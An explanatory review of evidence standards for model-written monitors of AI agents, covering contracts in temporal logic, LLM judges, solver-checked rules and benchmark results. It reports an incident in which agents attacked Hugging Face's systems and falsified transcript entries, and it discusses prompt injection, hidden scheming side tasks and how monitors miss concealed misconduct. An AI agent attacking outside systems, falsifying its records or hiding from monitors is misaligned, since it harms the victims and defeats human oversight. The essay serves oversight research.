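# Evidence standards for claims that model-written monitors can oversee AI agents

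## What it means to say that a model-written monitor oversees an agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a database or a payment system, over many steps. A person gives it a task in ordinary language. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. The agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of actions and results. For example, the trajectory of an agent that handles refunds for an online shop might show that it looked up an order, read the refund policy, requested a manager's approval and returned $30 to the customer's card.

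A monitor is anything that reads an agent's trajectory, during or after the run, and returns a verdict on it. A monitor can stop actions before they take effect if it works during the run, but afterwards it can only report. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as common practice to use a language model as the monitor, which reviews the agent's tool calls, its written reasoning, or both. Language models now also write monitors. A monitor is model-written if a language model produced its prompt, code or formal rules, regardless of who or what runs it.

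Developers want monitors because agents produce far more text than people can read. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. An incident in July 2026 illustrates the scale. About 700 agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside investigators then spent six days at OpenAI, and their findings appear in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. They had 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A token is a word or a piece of one, and a million tokens of English prose is longer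 than *War and Peace*.

Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did most of the reading for the investigators. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which people could only spot-check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and for some time nobody noticed. METR still judged that the work would have been infeasible in the time available without AI help. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) treats the limits of the investigation as proof that current means of keeping advanced AI in check are inadequate. Both judgements can be right, because people can need AI agents to do the reading and still lack good grounds for trusting them.

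### Who writes the rules and who applies them

Monitoring involves two jobs that papers often merge. The author decides what counts as misconduct and writes rules the operator can use. The operator applies them to a trajectory and produces the verdict. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the two jobs by defining a monitor as a language model paired with a prompt, where the prompt contains the instructions and the model applies them. The author can be a person or a language model. The operator can be a fixed program or a language model, and a language model in that role is called an LLM judge.

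| Author | Operator | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Fixed program | An accountant sets the expenses system to reject any claim above $75 without a receipt. |
| Person | Language model | A shop manager writes a page on what staff may promise customers, and a language model checks each day's chats against it. |
| Language model | Fixed program | A language model turns the shop's refund policy into a short script, and the script checks every refund. |
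| Language model | Language model | A language model drafts instructions for spotting wasteful travel bookings, and another reads the booking agent's records with those instructions. |

A monitor is model-written if a language model wrote it, whether a fixed program or a language model runs it. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), a language model drafted rules, people inspected them, and a fixed program then ran them. Storf and colleagues tested 15 prompts for LLM judges, 12 written by language models and three by hand.

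A fixed program and an LLM judge fail in different ways. A fixed program returns the same verdict on the same record every time, but it can check only for what its rules cover and the record shows. In the unsafe runs that Xiao and colleagues' program missed on one benchmark, the harm lay in the meaning of the agent's actions, which no test of tool calls could determine. An LLM judge can detect such harm, but it can also misread a transcript. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

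Treating writing the instructions and applying them as one job makes it hard to tell why a monitor does well. The instructions may be good, or the model applying them may be capable, and separating the two requires holding one constant while changing the other. Storf and colleagues kept the open model Kimi K2.6 as the judge and changed the prompt. Their score runs from 0.1 for guessing to 1 for a perfect monitor, and counts only settings at which the monitor flags at most a fifth of harmless trajectories. The best of the 15 prompts scored 0.19 higher than a minimal prompt, so the wording of the instructions mattered a good deal, at least for that judge.

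### Contracts, and auditing against them

A contract is an explicit statement of what an agent must and must not do, and under which assumptions, that someone can check against the agent's trajectory. Xiao and colleagues use a refund rule as their example. In plain words it has two clauses: approval must come before any refund, and no refund may exceed $42. Suppose approval has come through and the agent proposes to pay back $50. The approval clause holds, the limit fails, and the monitor blocks the payment before any money moves. A contract of this kind can also carry an assumption, for instance that the shop's authorisation service supplies valid information. If that service is faulty, the fault lies in the agent's surroundings, and the contract lets an auditor tell the two apart. (Xiao and colleagues write such clauses in a formal logic, from which software builds the checking program.)

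Contract-based auditing means judging an agent's trajectory clause by clause against a contract fixed independently of that run. Otherwise, someone could read the record first and then choose rules that it satisfies or breaks. A run can reach the correct result and still fail the audit. Xiao and colleagues audited recorded customer-service runs in which the model Claude 3.7 had reached the correct final result, and found that 97–99% of them broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With this rule in the contract, the share of tasks that the model completed without a violation in all four attempts was 0%. Without the rule, the share was between 19% and 59%, depending on the type of service. The audit identifies the broken clause, but people still have to decide how serious the breach is.

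"Contract" has a second meaning in *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026), where it refers to the terms on which someone hands work to a coding agent: the task, the agent's authority, the evidence it must provide at the end, and the conditions for accepting the work. Such a document can supply clauses for an audit, but its main purpose is to instruct the agent. From here on, "contract" means the checkable statement.

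### Five claims of rising strength

"The monitor can oversee the agent" may mean any of five things, and a study that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

The benchmark claim, the most modest, is that the monitor flags known rule-breaking on a benchmark, a fixed collection of labelled test cases. Supporting it requires both harmful and harmless labelled trajectories, because a monitor that flags everything would catch every harmful one. Xiao and colleagues meet this standard on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, 301 of them unsafe. Their monitor flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its flags were correct. However, they drew the contracts from R-Judge's own list of risk types, so the result gives little idea of how the monitor would do on risks outside that list.

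The new-task claim is that the monitor also works on tasks its makers had not seen. It requires additional evidence from a held-out test, which uses cases that played no part in building or choosing the monitor. Another experiment by Xiao and colleagues shows how much such a test can change the result. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the emails and documents that an agent reads. Without any defence, 47.7% of the attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded. Contracts drawn from the recorded attacks cut that to 0.79%. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut it to 11.1%, and even these used the benchmark's reference information about which targets were legitimate. Xiao and colleagues rightly treat the 0.79% figure as a diagnostic, and the 11.1% figure is the one relevant to new tasks.

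Storf and colleagues separated the two stages more fully. They chose their prompts on 2,000 artificial trajectories and tested them on 7,500 others, from agents running real code in sandboxes. The best monitors scored 0.853 and 0.866 on the scale described above. More tuning on the artificial trajectories mostly did not improve scores on the held-out ones, and in some cases lowered them.

The stronger-agent claim is that the monitor works on agents more capable than the model that wrote it. Much of the interest in the subject comes from the hope of using trusted models to check models that are not yet trusted. Research on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves, starts from the same hope. A study of this claim needs to measure the agent and the model that wrote the monitor on the same kind of work, and show how the monitor's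 misses change as the capability gap widens. Testing many agents is a start. Xiao and colleagues replayed one set of contracts over recorded runs of 23 models in customer-service tasks, and for 19 of them the monitor wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs. It caught every unsafe run by GPT-5 and o1, two of the strongest models, but the sample included only 14 such runs from GPT-5 and three from o1 because these models seldom broke the rules. The replay also varies only the agent, not the model that wrote the monitor, so it cannot by itself show what a capability gap does.

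The distinction between a monitor's author and its operator matters here too. A fixed program enforces a $42 limit as strictly on a highly capable agent as on a less capable one, but a weaker author may not foresee what the more capable agent could do within that limit. If the operator is an LLM judge, it may also fail to understand what it reads.

The concealment claim is that the monitor catches agents with a reason to hide their misconduct. Results about capability do not settle it, since even a very capable agent may have nothing to hide, while a weak one may try to hide things and do it badly. The evidence has to come from agents that are trying to avoid notice, ideally for reasons of their own. Storf and colleagues studied scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that an agent's developers do not want. Because current models rarely do this unprompted, the researchers gave agents a secret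 harmful side task and deleted the instruction from the record before the monitor read it. They call the setting semi-realistic and accept that real scheming may look different. That seems right, because the test shows that monitors can detect hidden aims assigned by researchers but leaves open how an agent would behave if it had arrived at such an aim itself.

An agent that conceals its actions may also falsify the record the monitor reads. METR estimated that agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, though only in small-scale trials that were easy to spot. A monitor that reads a false record accurately will still return a wrong verdict, so evidence for the concealment claim has to include some check on the trajectory itself.

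The reliance claim, that people can depend on the monitor in deployment, is the one that matters to a company or a regulator. It needs evidence about the whole arrangement around the monitor. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators working inside a developer should test six claims, including that monitors cover every internal setting in which agents run, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that the monitors themselves are trusted. Somebody also has to act on the flags. In the system OpenAI describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), four automated layers come before a human response, which can also fail. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having a human overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that long use of AI systems erodes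 the skills an overseer needs.

Whether it is reasonable to rely on a monitor also depends on the purpose. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested several language models on agent transcripts that people had labelled. At a setting where the models wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the best of them caught nearly all the cheating on test tasks and about 80% of the cases in which an agent hid its abilities. The paper concludes that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but are not a feasible way to catch almost every case. A company might reasonably use a monitor for its quarterly statistics but not rely on the same monitor to guard a payment system.

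### Demonstrations and established findings

A demonstration shows that a method worked at least once, in a setting the researchers chose. A finding is established when it has held under stated conditions in independent tests that could have refuted it. Demonstrations are useful because one success refutes the view that a method cannot work at all. But they accumulate quickly in young fields such as AI monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

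In a pilot study of 64 runs on small programming tasks, Schmalbach compared coding agents given an ordinary request with agents given an explicit delegation contract. Three language-model reviewers then scored each result on a fixed rubric. The contracts improved the evidence that agents handed back in 22 of 30 matched pairs and worsened it in none. This is a clear demonstration, but it lacks independent tests, because the reviewers came from the same model family as the agents and nobody else had repeated the work. The pilot also could not test whether contracts prevent violations, because every run passed its hidden tests and no agent went outside its permitted files, with or without a contract. Schmalbach acknowledges this and calls for harder tasks.

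### The premises behind the claims

Suppose a team reports that its model-written refund monitor caught 95 of 100 bad refunds. Several things must be true before this result supports even the more modest claims about oversight.

The contract has to state what people meant. The manager who asked for "approval first" presumably meant approval of the specific refund, and a clause satisfied by any earlier approval in the record is a different rule. The labels also have to be right, because they serve as ground truth, the answers treated as correct when someone scores the monitor's verdicts. If some of the 100 refunds were legitimate, the score is wrong, and no improvement to the monitor would reveal the error.

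A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful trajectories that it fails to flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. To interpret these rates, readers need to know the base rate, which is the share of all trajectories that are harmful, and how the test cases were chosen. The base rate affects what the error rates imply for the people who handle the flags. The choice of test cases can change the measured rates themselves. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them.

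The monitor's errors have to be independent of the agent's. If both come from the same model, or from models with similar training, the monitor may misjudge the same cases that the agent gets wrong. METR faced a version of this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack in which GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part. METR could not rule out that the model had misled its investigators.

The result also has to transfer to other tools, other organisations and later models. This premise can hold only for a time, because agents keep changing. Taylor and colleagues, who test new models before release, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

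## How a language model turns written rules into a monitor

The refund rule requires approval before any refund and caps the amount at $42. A language model can turn this rule into a monitor in three ways. It can write a prompt that tells an LLM judge what to look for in each record. It can write a program that checks for an approval and compares the amount with 42. Or it can write a formal contract in a logical notation precise enough for standard software to generate the checking program from it. The three methods differ in how much work a language model still does while the agent runs, and therefore in where mistakes can occur.

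### A prompt for an LLM judge

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that uses language models both to write the rules for a monitor and to judge whether an agent followed them. A language model reads the agent's system prompt, the instructions a company gives the agent before it deals with customers, and extracts every checkable rule. It is told to skip anything the text only implies. For an airline's agent, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent may write to customers and 36 about the order of its steps. LLM judges then compare a finished trajectory with the rules, one group at a time, list the breaches and give a score out of 100. AgentPex combines the scores arithmetically, which is the only step that doesn't use a model.

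In one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel two duplicate bookings. The agent cancelled the right ones and received full marks on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations that scores mainly the final state of the company's database. AgentPex scored the run 85. Its judges flagged, among other things, four times when the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the airline's rules forbid. They also flagged that the agent never checked whether the cancellations had gone through. That requirement came from a plan AgentPex's model wrote for the task, so a model that writes monitors can add requirements as well as misread existing ones.

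AgentPex flagged at least one breach in 48 of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full marks. The accuracy of that count depends on both the rule extraction and the judging. Sharma and colleagues checked 13 of the flagged breaches by hand and found no false alarms. They also compared ten extracted rules with the original instructions, and nine matched fully while one had lost a condition. These samples are small and come only from the telecom tasks. They include only two runs that the judge had passed, so they provide little evidence of how often it misses a breach. One instruction can also end up in two groups of rules, in which case the judges penalise the same mistake twice.

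An LLM judge can also work from a fixed contract. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026), one pass of a model writes a contract for the task and freezes it. Another pass checks the trajectory against each item in the contract, marks the item as satisfied, partly satisfied, failed or omitted, and cites the turns that support the mark. Ordinary code then computes the scores. Freezing the contract stops the judge from adjusting the rules to fit the run, though the judge still decides what counts as satisfying them. Other designs separate writing the rules from applying them less strictly. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised its audit prompt over five rounds and then applied the result itself.

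### A program

For the refund rule, a program needs little more than this:

```python
def allow_refund(approved, amount):
    return approved and amount <= 42
```

A programmer can easily test such a function. But the monitor also has to determine from the trajectory whether anyone approved the refund, which can be harder than applying the rule.

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model is given a safety request in ordinary language and a description of the agent. It writes a policy function in Python, a list of the inputs the function needs, and a separate set of constraints. A constraint states what must be true before or after the function runs, for instance that any amount above 42 leads to a refusal. A model then looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, the system picks the most plausible reading. Next,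 a model writes test cases and repairs the function until it passes them. Finally, Nagini, a program that proves properties of Python code, tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints in every case. If the proof fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

The proof shows that the code satisfies the constraints, but a model wrote both from the same request. If the model misread a limit per customer as a limit per refund, both could contain the mistake and the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge this and say the verification is sound only if a person confirms that the constraints match the intention. The proof also doesn't cover the inputs the function receives while the agent is running. A language model fills these in before each decision by reading the agent's text, and if it records an approval that nobody gave, the verified function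 will allow the refund.

On Agent Security Bench, where attackers plant instructions in an agent's inputs or memory, VeriGuard cut the average attack success rate from 52% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. An LLM judge with the same information also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40% of its tasks under the judge, against 63% with VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the formal proof, so this benchmark cannot measure how much security the proof contributes. On Mind2Web-SC, which tests whether agents respect limits on what particular users may do online, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions, but the rules allowed roughly one in eleven of the actions it blocked.

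A program can also run without a language model, but it then applies even a badly written rule exactly as written. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a model extracted rules from the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, and a fixed gate applied them using only facts from tool results and the user's messages. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated. The blocked tools included the two lookup tools that the agent needed for authentication, so no conversation could continue beyond that step. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could even check a flight's status.

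Yu and colleagues caught such defects by mechanically comparing each rule with the tool descriptions. This check repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer. They also replayed rules over recorded runs, and found one in a development domain that would have refused 96% of the relevant calls in runs that completed their tasks. With the corrected rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. These checks find rules that cannot work or that interfere with good runs, but they are less suited to finding a rule that runs without problems and forbids too little.

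### A formal contract

The rule that approval must come before a refund is about order, so nobody can tell whether an agent followed it by looking at the refund call alone. Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, expresses such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for describing sequences of events. They use a version that has four main operators and applies to sequences that end, as an agent's session does.

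| Operator | Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | G | The condition holds at every action from now on. | Every refund is at most $42. |
| Eventually | F | The condition holds at this action or a later one. | After a refund, the agent sends a confirmation at some point. |
| Next | X | The condition holds at the agent's next action. | After a refund request, the agent's next action is to look up the policy. |
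| Until | U | One condition holds up to the moment when another comes true, and the other does come true. | The agent makes no refund until an approval arrives. |

The refund rule needs "until" for the approval and "always" for the limit:

(¬refund U approval) ∧ G(refund → amount ≤ 42)

Here ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". In words, the agent makes no refund until an approval arrives, and every refund is at most 42.

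The language model first writes this formula as a template with placeholders, such as (¬a U b) ∧ G(a → c), which captures the logical structure of the rule. A fixed program then binds each placeholder to a predicate, a yes-or-no test that the monitor can compute from the record. In the refund example, *a* becomes a test of whether the agent is calling the refund tool, and *c* becomes a test of whether the amount in that call is 42 or less. ContrAgent has about twenty types of predicate, including tests of which tool the agent called, what a tool returned, how often the agent has used a tool and what permissions it holds. This fixed set of predicates prevents the model from inventing a test that no program could run, but it also means that a rule such as "be polite about refusals" has no real equivalent in a contract.

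ContrAgent then translates the formula back into ordinary language so that a person can compare it with the original policy. This comparison needs care because "until" in this logic requires the approval to arrive eventually. If a customer only asks about delivery times, the session will end with no approval and no refund, which violates the formula above even though a shop probably wouldn't want it treated as a violation. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues add a clause to a similar ordering rule so that it accepts sessions without a refund, but a reviewer who reads "no refunds until approval" could easily overlook the difference.

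A full contract pairs a guarantee, which is what the agent must do, with an assumption about its surroundings, such as that the authorisation service mentioned earlier is working. The guarantee binds the agent only if the assumption holds. In their refund example, Xiao and colleagues use an assumption that is always true, so the guarantee always binds the agent. A customer's request for a refund belongs in the guarantee rather than the assumption, because it creates a duty during the run.

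Software turns each part into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and one definite move for every possible event. Three states are enough for the refund guarantee: waiting for approval, approved, and broken. An approval moves the machine from waiting to approved. A refund in the waiting state, or a refund above $42 in any state, moves it to broken, and it never leaves that state. (In practice, ContrAgent simplifies the formula after each action instead of building the whole machine beforehand. The simplified formula plays the part of the state.)

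The monitor reports one of three values for the contract. ACTIVE means that neither the assumption nor the guarantee has permanently failed, though the agent may still have outstanding duties. FAIL means that the agent has permanently broken the guarantee while the assumption could still hold. IDLE means that the assumption has permanently failed, so the contract no longer binds the agent.

In the refund example, the contract starts as ACTIVE and stays ACTIVE when the approval comes through. The agent then proposes to refund $50. Before the refund tool runs, the monitor evaluates its predicates and finds that the agent is calling the refund tool with an amount above $42. No later action could repair this, so the contract's value becomes FAIL and the monitor blocks the call. It removes the rejected call from its record and sends the agent a message that identifies the contract and explains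 the problem. If the agent then proposes $40, the contract is still ACTIVE and the payment goes ahead. IDLE cannot occur in this example because the contract's assumption is always true. With the assumption about the authorisation service, an invalid reply from the service would produce IDLE.

An auditor can run the same automaton over a finished record. For a simple prohibition, the result matches what the live monitor would have found. But if a rule uses "eventually", such as one requiring a confirmation at some point after every refund, nothing that happens during the session can show that the confirmation will never come, so the live monitor has no action to block. ContrAgent reminds the agent of any outstanding duty as the session closes, and the value becomes FAIL only if the agent still does not comply.

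The language model has no part in this once the contract exists. Software can also check whether all the contracts in a library can be satisfied at once, and would detect a conflict if one allowed at most five calls to a tool and another required more than seven. It cannot detect a rule that is consistent with the others but misstates the policy. Errors can therefore enter through the model's template, the choice of predicates and the human review. They can also enter through the record of events, because Xiao and colleagues assume that the surrounding software reports every event faithfully. The paper leaves the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

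### What ContrAgent's tests measured

ContrAgent's main live test uses SOPBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents follow standard operating procedures. In *AgentOrca*, an earlier version of the benchmark, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote each rule in ordinary language for the agent and in code as the answer key. To book a driving test, for example, a user must be old enough, be eligible and ask for a valid time. Language models then generated cases that varied which conditions were met, so the code could determine the right decision in each case.

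Xiao and colleagues tested an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash in seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a university, with 40 tasks in each. They measured success as the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety as the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden action did not go through.

| Arrangement | Mean success | Mean safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
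| Agent without the procedures | 91% | 32% | none |
| Agent with the procedures in its prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The rise in safety from 32% to 98% overstates ContrAgent's benefit, because the agent that scored 32% had never seen the rules. The agent with the procedures in its prompt is a fairer comparison. ContrAgent scored only four points higher than that agent on safety, but 26 points higher on success. The prompted agent refused many requests that it should have granted, and did so more often as the number of rules grew. When tasks had ten or more constraints, it completed 18% of those that the procedures permitted, while ContrAgent's agent completed all of them. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety fell to 45%,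 while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor cannot make a weak agent more capable.

This is good evidence that a fixed program can enforce correct rules quickly and without blocking much legitimate work. It is weak evidence about a language model's ability to write the rules, because SOPBench already stores each procedure as a structured tree of conditions, and Xiao and colleagues compiled their contracts from that tree. They barely tested the hard step, which is translating loose prose into logic.

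With no monitor, 32% of the forbidden tasks still ended safely, so the 98% is not a detection rate either. The replay over recorded runs of 23 models, also from SOPBench, is a better guide to detection. The contracts caught 75.1% of the 5,435 unsafe runs. When Xiao and colleagues gave the monitor perfect information about the most influential predicate, the figure rose only to 75.4%. They conclude that the monitor reads the record well enough, and that it missed the other quarter because the library does not cover the relevant rules. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test, the replay caught 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs.

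On R-Judge, ContrAgent reached an F1 score of 91.8%, a measure that is high only when the monitor flags most unsafe records and most of its flags are correct. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 74.4%, and the benchmark's human baseline is about 89%. ContrAgent exceeded that baseline with only seven contracts, though it had help from the benchmark's own list of risk types. AgentAuditor, an LLM judge that uses a memory of earlier cases, did better than ContrAgent. *R-Judge* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reported that 11 language models were far from reliable at recognising risks and that simple prompt changes did not help.

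For the test on τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues built a library of 37 rules for the airline, retail and telecom policies. They included only rules that can be checked from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out rules that need facts from the company's database. For example, a ban on changing basic-economy bookings depends on the booking's fare class, which the call to change the booking may not include. When ContrAgent finds no violations in a run, the agent may still have broken a rule outside those 37, so the true rate of violations could be higher.

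Even this partial library detected violations in runs that reached the right final state. GPT-4.1-mini reached that state in all four attempts on 17.5% of telecom tasks, but did so without a violation on only 2.6%. In the same domain, o4-mini broke the rules by acting before it looked up the customer's data usage in 46% of its otherwise successful runs.

Two of the paper's three authors, Xiao and Liu, are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent's code is based on the company's open-source monitoring software. Sponsio therefore has an interest in the results, which makes replication by an independent team more valuable. This interest is not a reason to dismiss the results, particularly since the code is public.

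### Rules that a solver checks

ContrAgent relies on people to catch a bad rule. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a solver before the human review. The system defends agents against instructions that attackers hide in emails and web pages. It describes each proposed action with a fixed set of fields, each of which has a limited number of possible values. One field might record whether the task permits the tool, another whether the action sends data outside, and a third whether a recipient's address came from the user or from untrusted content.

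A language model proposes rules over these fields, using tool descriptions, harmless tasks and past attacks. People specify safety properties in advance, such as that untrusted content must never cause data to leave the system. The Z3 solver then searches for any combination of field values for which the proposed rules would allow what a safety property forbids. If it finds one, the model must revise the rules. If none exists, administrators review and freeze the rules.

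Because the fields have finitely many values, the solver can cover every combination, which no set of test cases could do. The guarantee covers only the safety properties that someone stated, and it assumes the fields are correct. While the agent runs, a fixed program applies the rules, but a language model fills in some of the fields, including the source of an address. If that model gets the source wrong, the program can make the wrong decision even if the rule is sound.

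In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to propose the rules over ten rounds, with human review. On the benchmark AgentDyn, with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, ActGov cut the share of successful attacks from 8.6% to 0.7%, or from about 24 to two in a test set of 280 cases. The share of tasks completed in runs without attacks also fell, from 77% to 60%. Other experiments dropped the human review and compared rules written by three models, with the same data and the same agent. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded under each model's rules. The agent completed 53% of its tasks under the rules from DeepSeek-v4-pro, but only about 30% under those from the other two models, whose rules were safe mainly because they blocked so much.

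The same thing happened when Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on AgentDojo to AgentDyn. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. A solver that checks only for dangerous permissions will accept such rules, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence without the completion rate.

### A record for later audits

All these monitors need their rules before they read a trajectory. A company that changes its rules may want to check thousands of stored trajectories against the new ones, and rereading them all for each new rule is expensive. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tried having a model write a record of each trajectory instead of writing the rules. This writer model reads the trajectory once, without seeing any policy, and produces a ledger, a short factual account of the agent's actions. When a policy arrives, a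 reader model checks the ledger against it and reaches a verdict without opening the original trajectory or using a fixed program.

The test used 900 trajectories from three benchmarks, with scripts that worked out the correct answers from the tool logs. The measure was AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a run that breaks the policy as more suspicious than one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The same small model read either the ledger or the full trajectory. It did significantly better with the ledger on four of eight groups of policies, and the other four showed no significant difference. Checking eight policies against a long trajectory took about a fifth as many tokens with the ledger, including the tokens used to write it.

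For policies that combine several facts, the small model with ledgers scored 0.777, while a model more than twice its size scored 0.713 on the full trajectories. Most of the gain over reading the full trajectories came from a single policy, which forbade emails to anyone the user had not mentioned. When Nagarajan and colleagues limited false alarms to 10%, the small model with ledgers caught only 60% of the violations of these multi-fact policies, compared with 45% for the larger model.

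Errors occur when the writer of a ledger leaves something out. One fixed-format ledger merged ten purchases into a single line and left out the amount needed to check a spending rule. Ledgers did much worse than reading the full trajectory on computer-use tasks (0.770 against 0.896), where the evidence was in long files and command outputs. They also did worse on policies about the content of messages. An omission affects every later audit of the run, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise companies to keep the original trajectories. They did not test agents that try to keep evidence out of the ledger.

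### Evidence from the agent itself

A delegation contract of the kind Schmalbach studied requires the agent to report a summary, a list of changed files with reasons, the commands it ran, its test results and any known limitations. Agents readily supplied this evidence when a contract required it but seldom did otherwise. The share of reports that listed changed files with reasons rose from 7% with an ordinary request to 93% with a contract, and the share that stated known limitations rose from 0% to 80%. Four runs used a stricter template that also required a section on remaining risks, and only those four reports contained one. The standard contracts increased token use by 13% and running time by 38%.

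The agent describes its own work, which is an obvious weakness. One agent, working from an ordinary request, reported that four previously failing tests now passed, when only two had been failing. The repair itself was sound, and two of the three language models that reviewed the report noticed the error. Schmalbach's study therefore also used programs, without a model, to run hidden tests and compare the changed files with the permitted list. Where the task was to write new tests, a program planted a defect in the code to test whether they would catch it.

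A language model also helped produce these checks. Following Schmalbach's written design, an AI assistant from the same Claude family as the agents and reviewers built the test environment, ran the agents, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. Schmalbach kept the prompts, code changes, reviews and scripts, so others can examine whether the hidden tests were good enough to expose a bad repair.

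## How this work relates to earlier research on monitoring and scalable oversight

Runtime verification is the field of computer science that checks a running program's events against a formal specification. Software engineers were generating monitors from such specifications long before language models could write the specifications. Most of what a tool such as ContrAgent does with a finished contract comes from this field and relies on theorems that a new study doesn't have to test again. Having a language model write the specification is much newer, and only experiments can show how well it works.

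### Monitors built from formal rules

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) contrasts runtime verification, which checks only whether one observed run of a system obeys a rule, with model checking, which examines every possible run and needs a precise model of the system. Nobody has such a model of an agent that runs on a language model. Runtime verification works on systems whose internals nobody can inspect, and for most logics it is computationally far easier than model checking.

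Bauer and colleagues also gave a procedure that turns a formula of linear temporal logic into an automaton with three possible verdicts. The verdict is "true" if every continuation of the run would satisfy the formula, "false" if none would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For the clause "no refund until approval", the verdict starts as inconclusive, then becomes permanently false if a refund comes first or permanently true if an approval does. The verdict on "every refund is at most $42" can become false but never true, because a later refund could always be too large. They proved that their automaton is as small as a deterministic one can be and that it reaches a true or false verdict at the earliest possible step.

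Such a monitor always returns "inconclusive" for some rules that use "eventually", such as the rule that requires a confirmation after every refund. A four-valued version of the logic splits "inconclusive" into "presumably true", when no confirmation is outstanding, and "presumably false", when one is. These verdicts are more useful to someone who has to judge a session before it ends.

ContrAgent's method of simplifying the formula after each action is also old and is called formula progression. In *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) proved that it gives correct verdicts under the three-valued logic, and they checked every step of the proof with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

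### What a monitor can enforce

Some monitors watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. The monitor can use only the steps taken so far in the current run, and it has to reject a bad run after finitely many of them. So every violation of an enforceable rule must occur within finitely many steps, and nothing the program does afterward can undo it.

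The policy "send no message after reading a file" meets this condition, and a two-state automaton can enforce it. "Nobody may be denied a resource forever" does not, because access could always be granted later. Adding a deadline solves that problem, since a wait that exceeds the limit can be detected after a finite time.

Rules against leaking information fail for a different reason. An agent's email reveals a customer's diagnosis if the email would have been different had the diagnosis been different, and a monitor can't determine that from a single trajectory. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as no emails at all once the agent has opened the medical file, but this also blocks harmless messages.

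Schneider's limit applies to monitors that halt a program. Later theorists proved that a monitor able to insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules that a halting monitor cannot. Monitors can also detect more than they can enforce. Bauer and colleagues showed that a monitor can give useful verdicts on safety properties, on their mirror image (rules that some good thing happens within finitely many steps), and on some other properties.

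### Contracts between parts of a system

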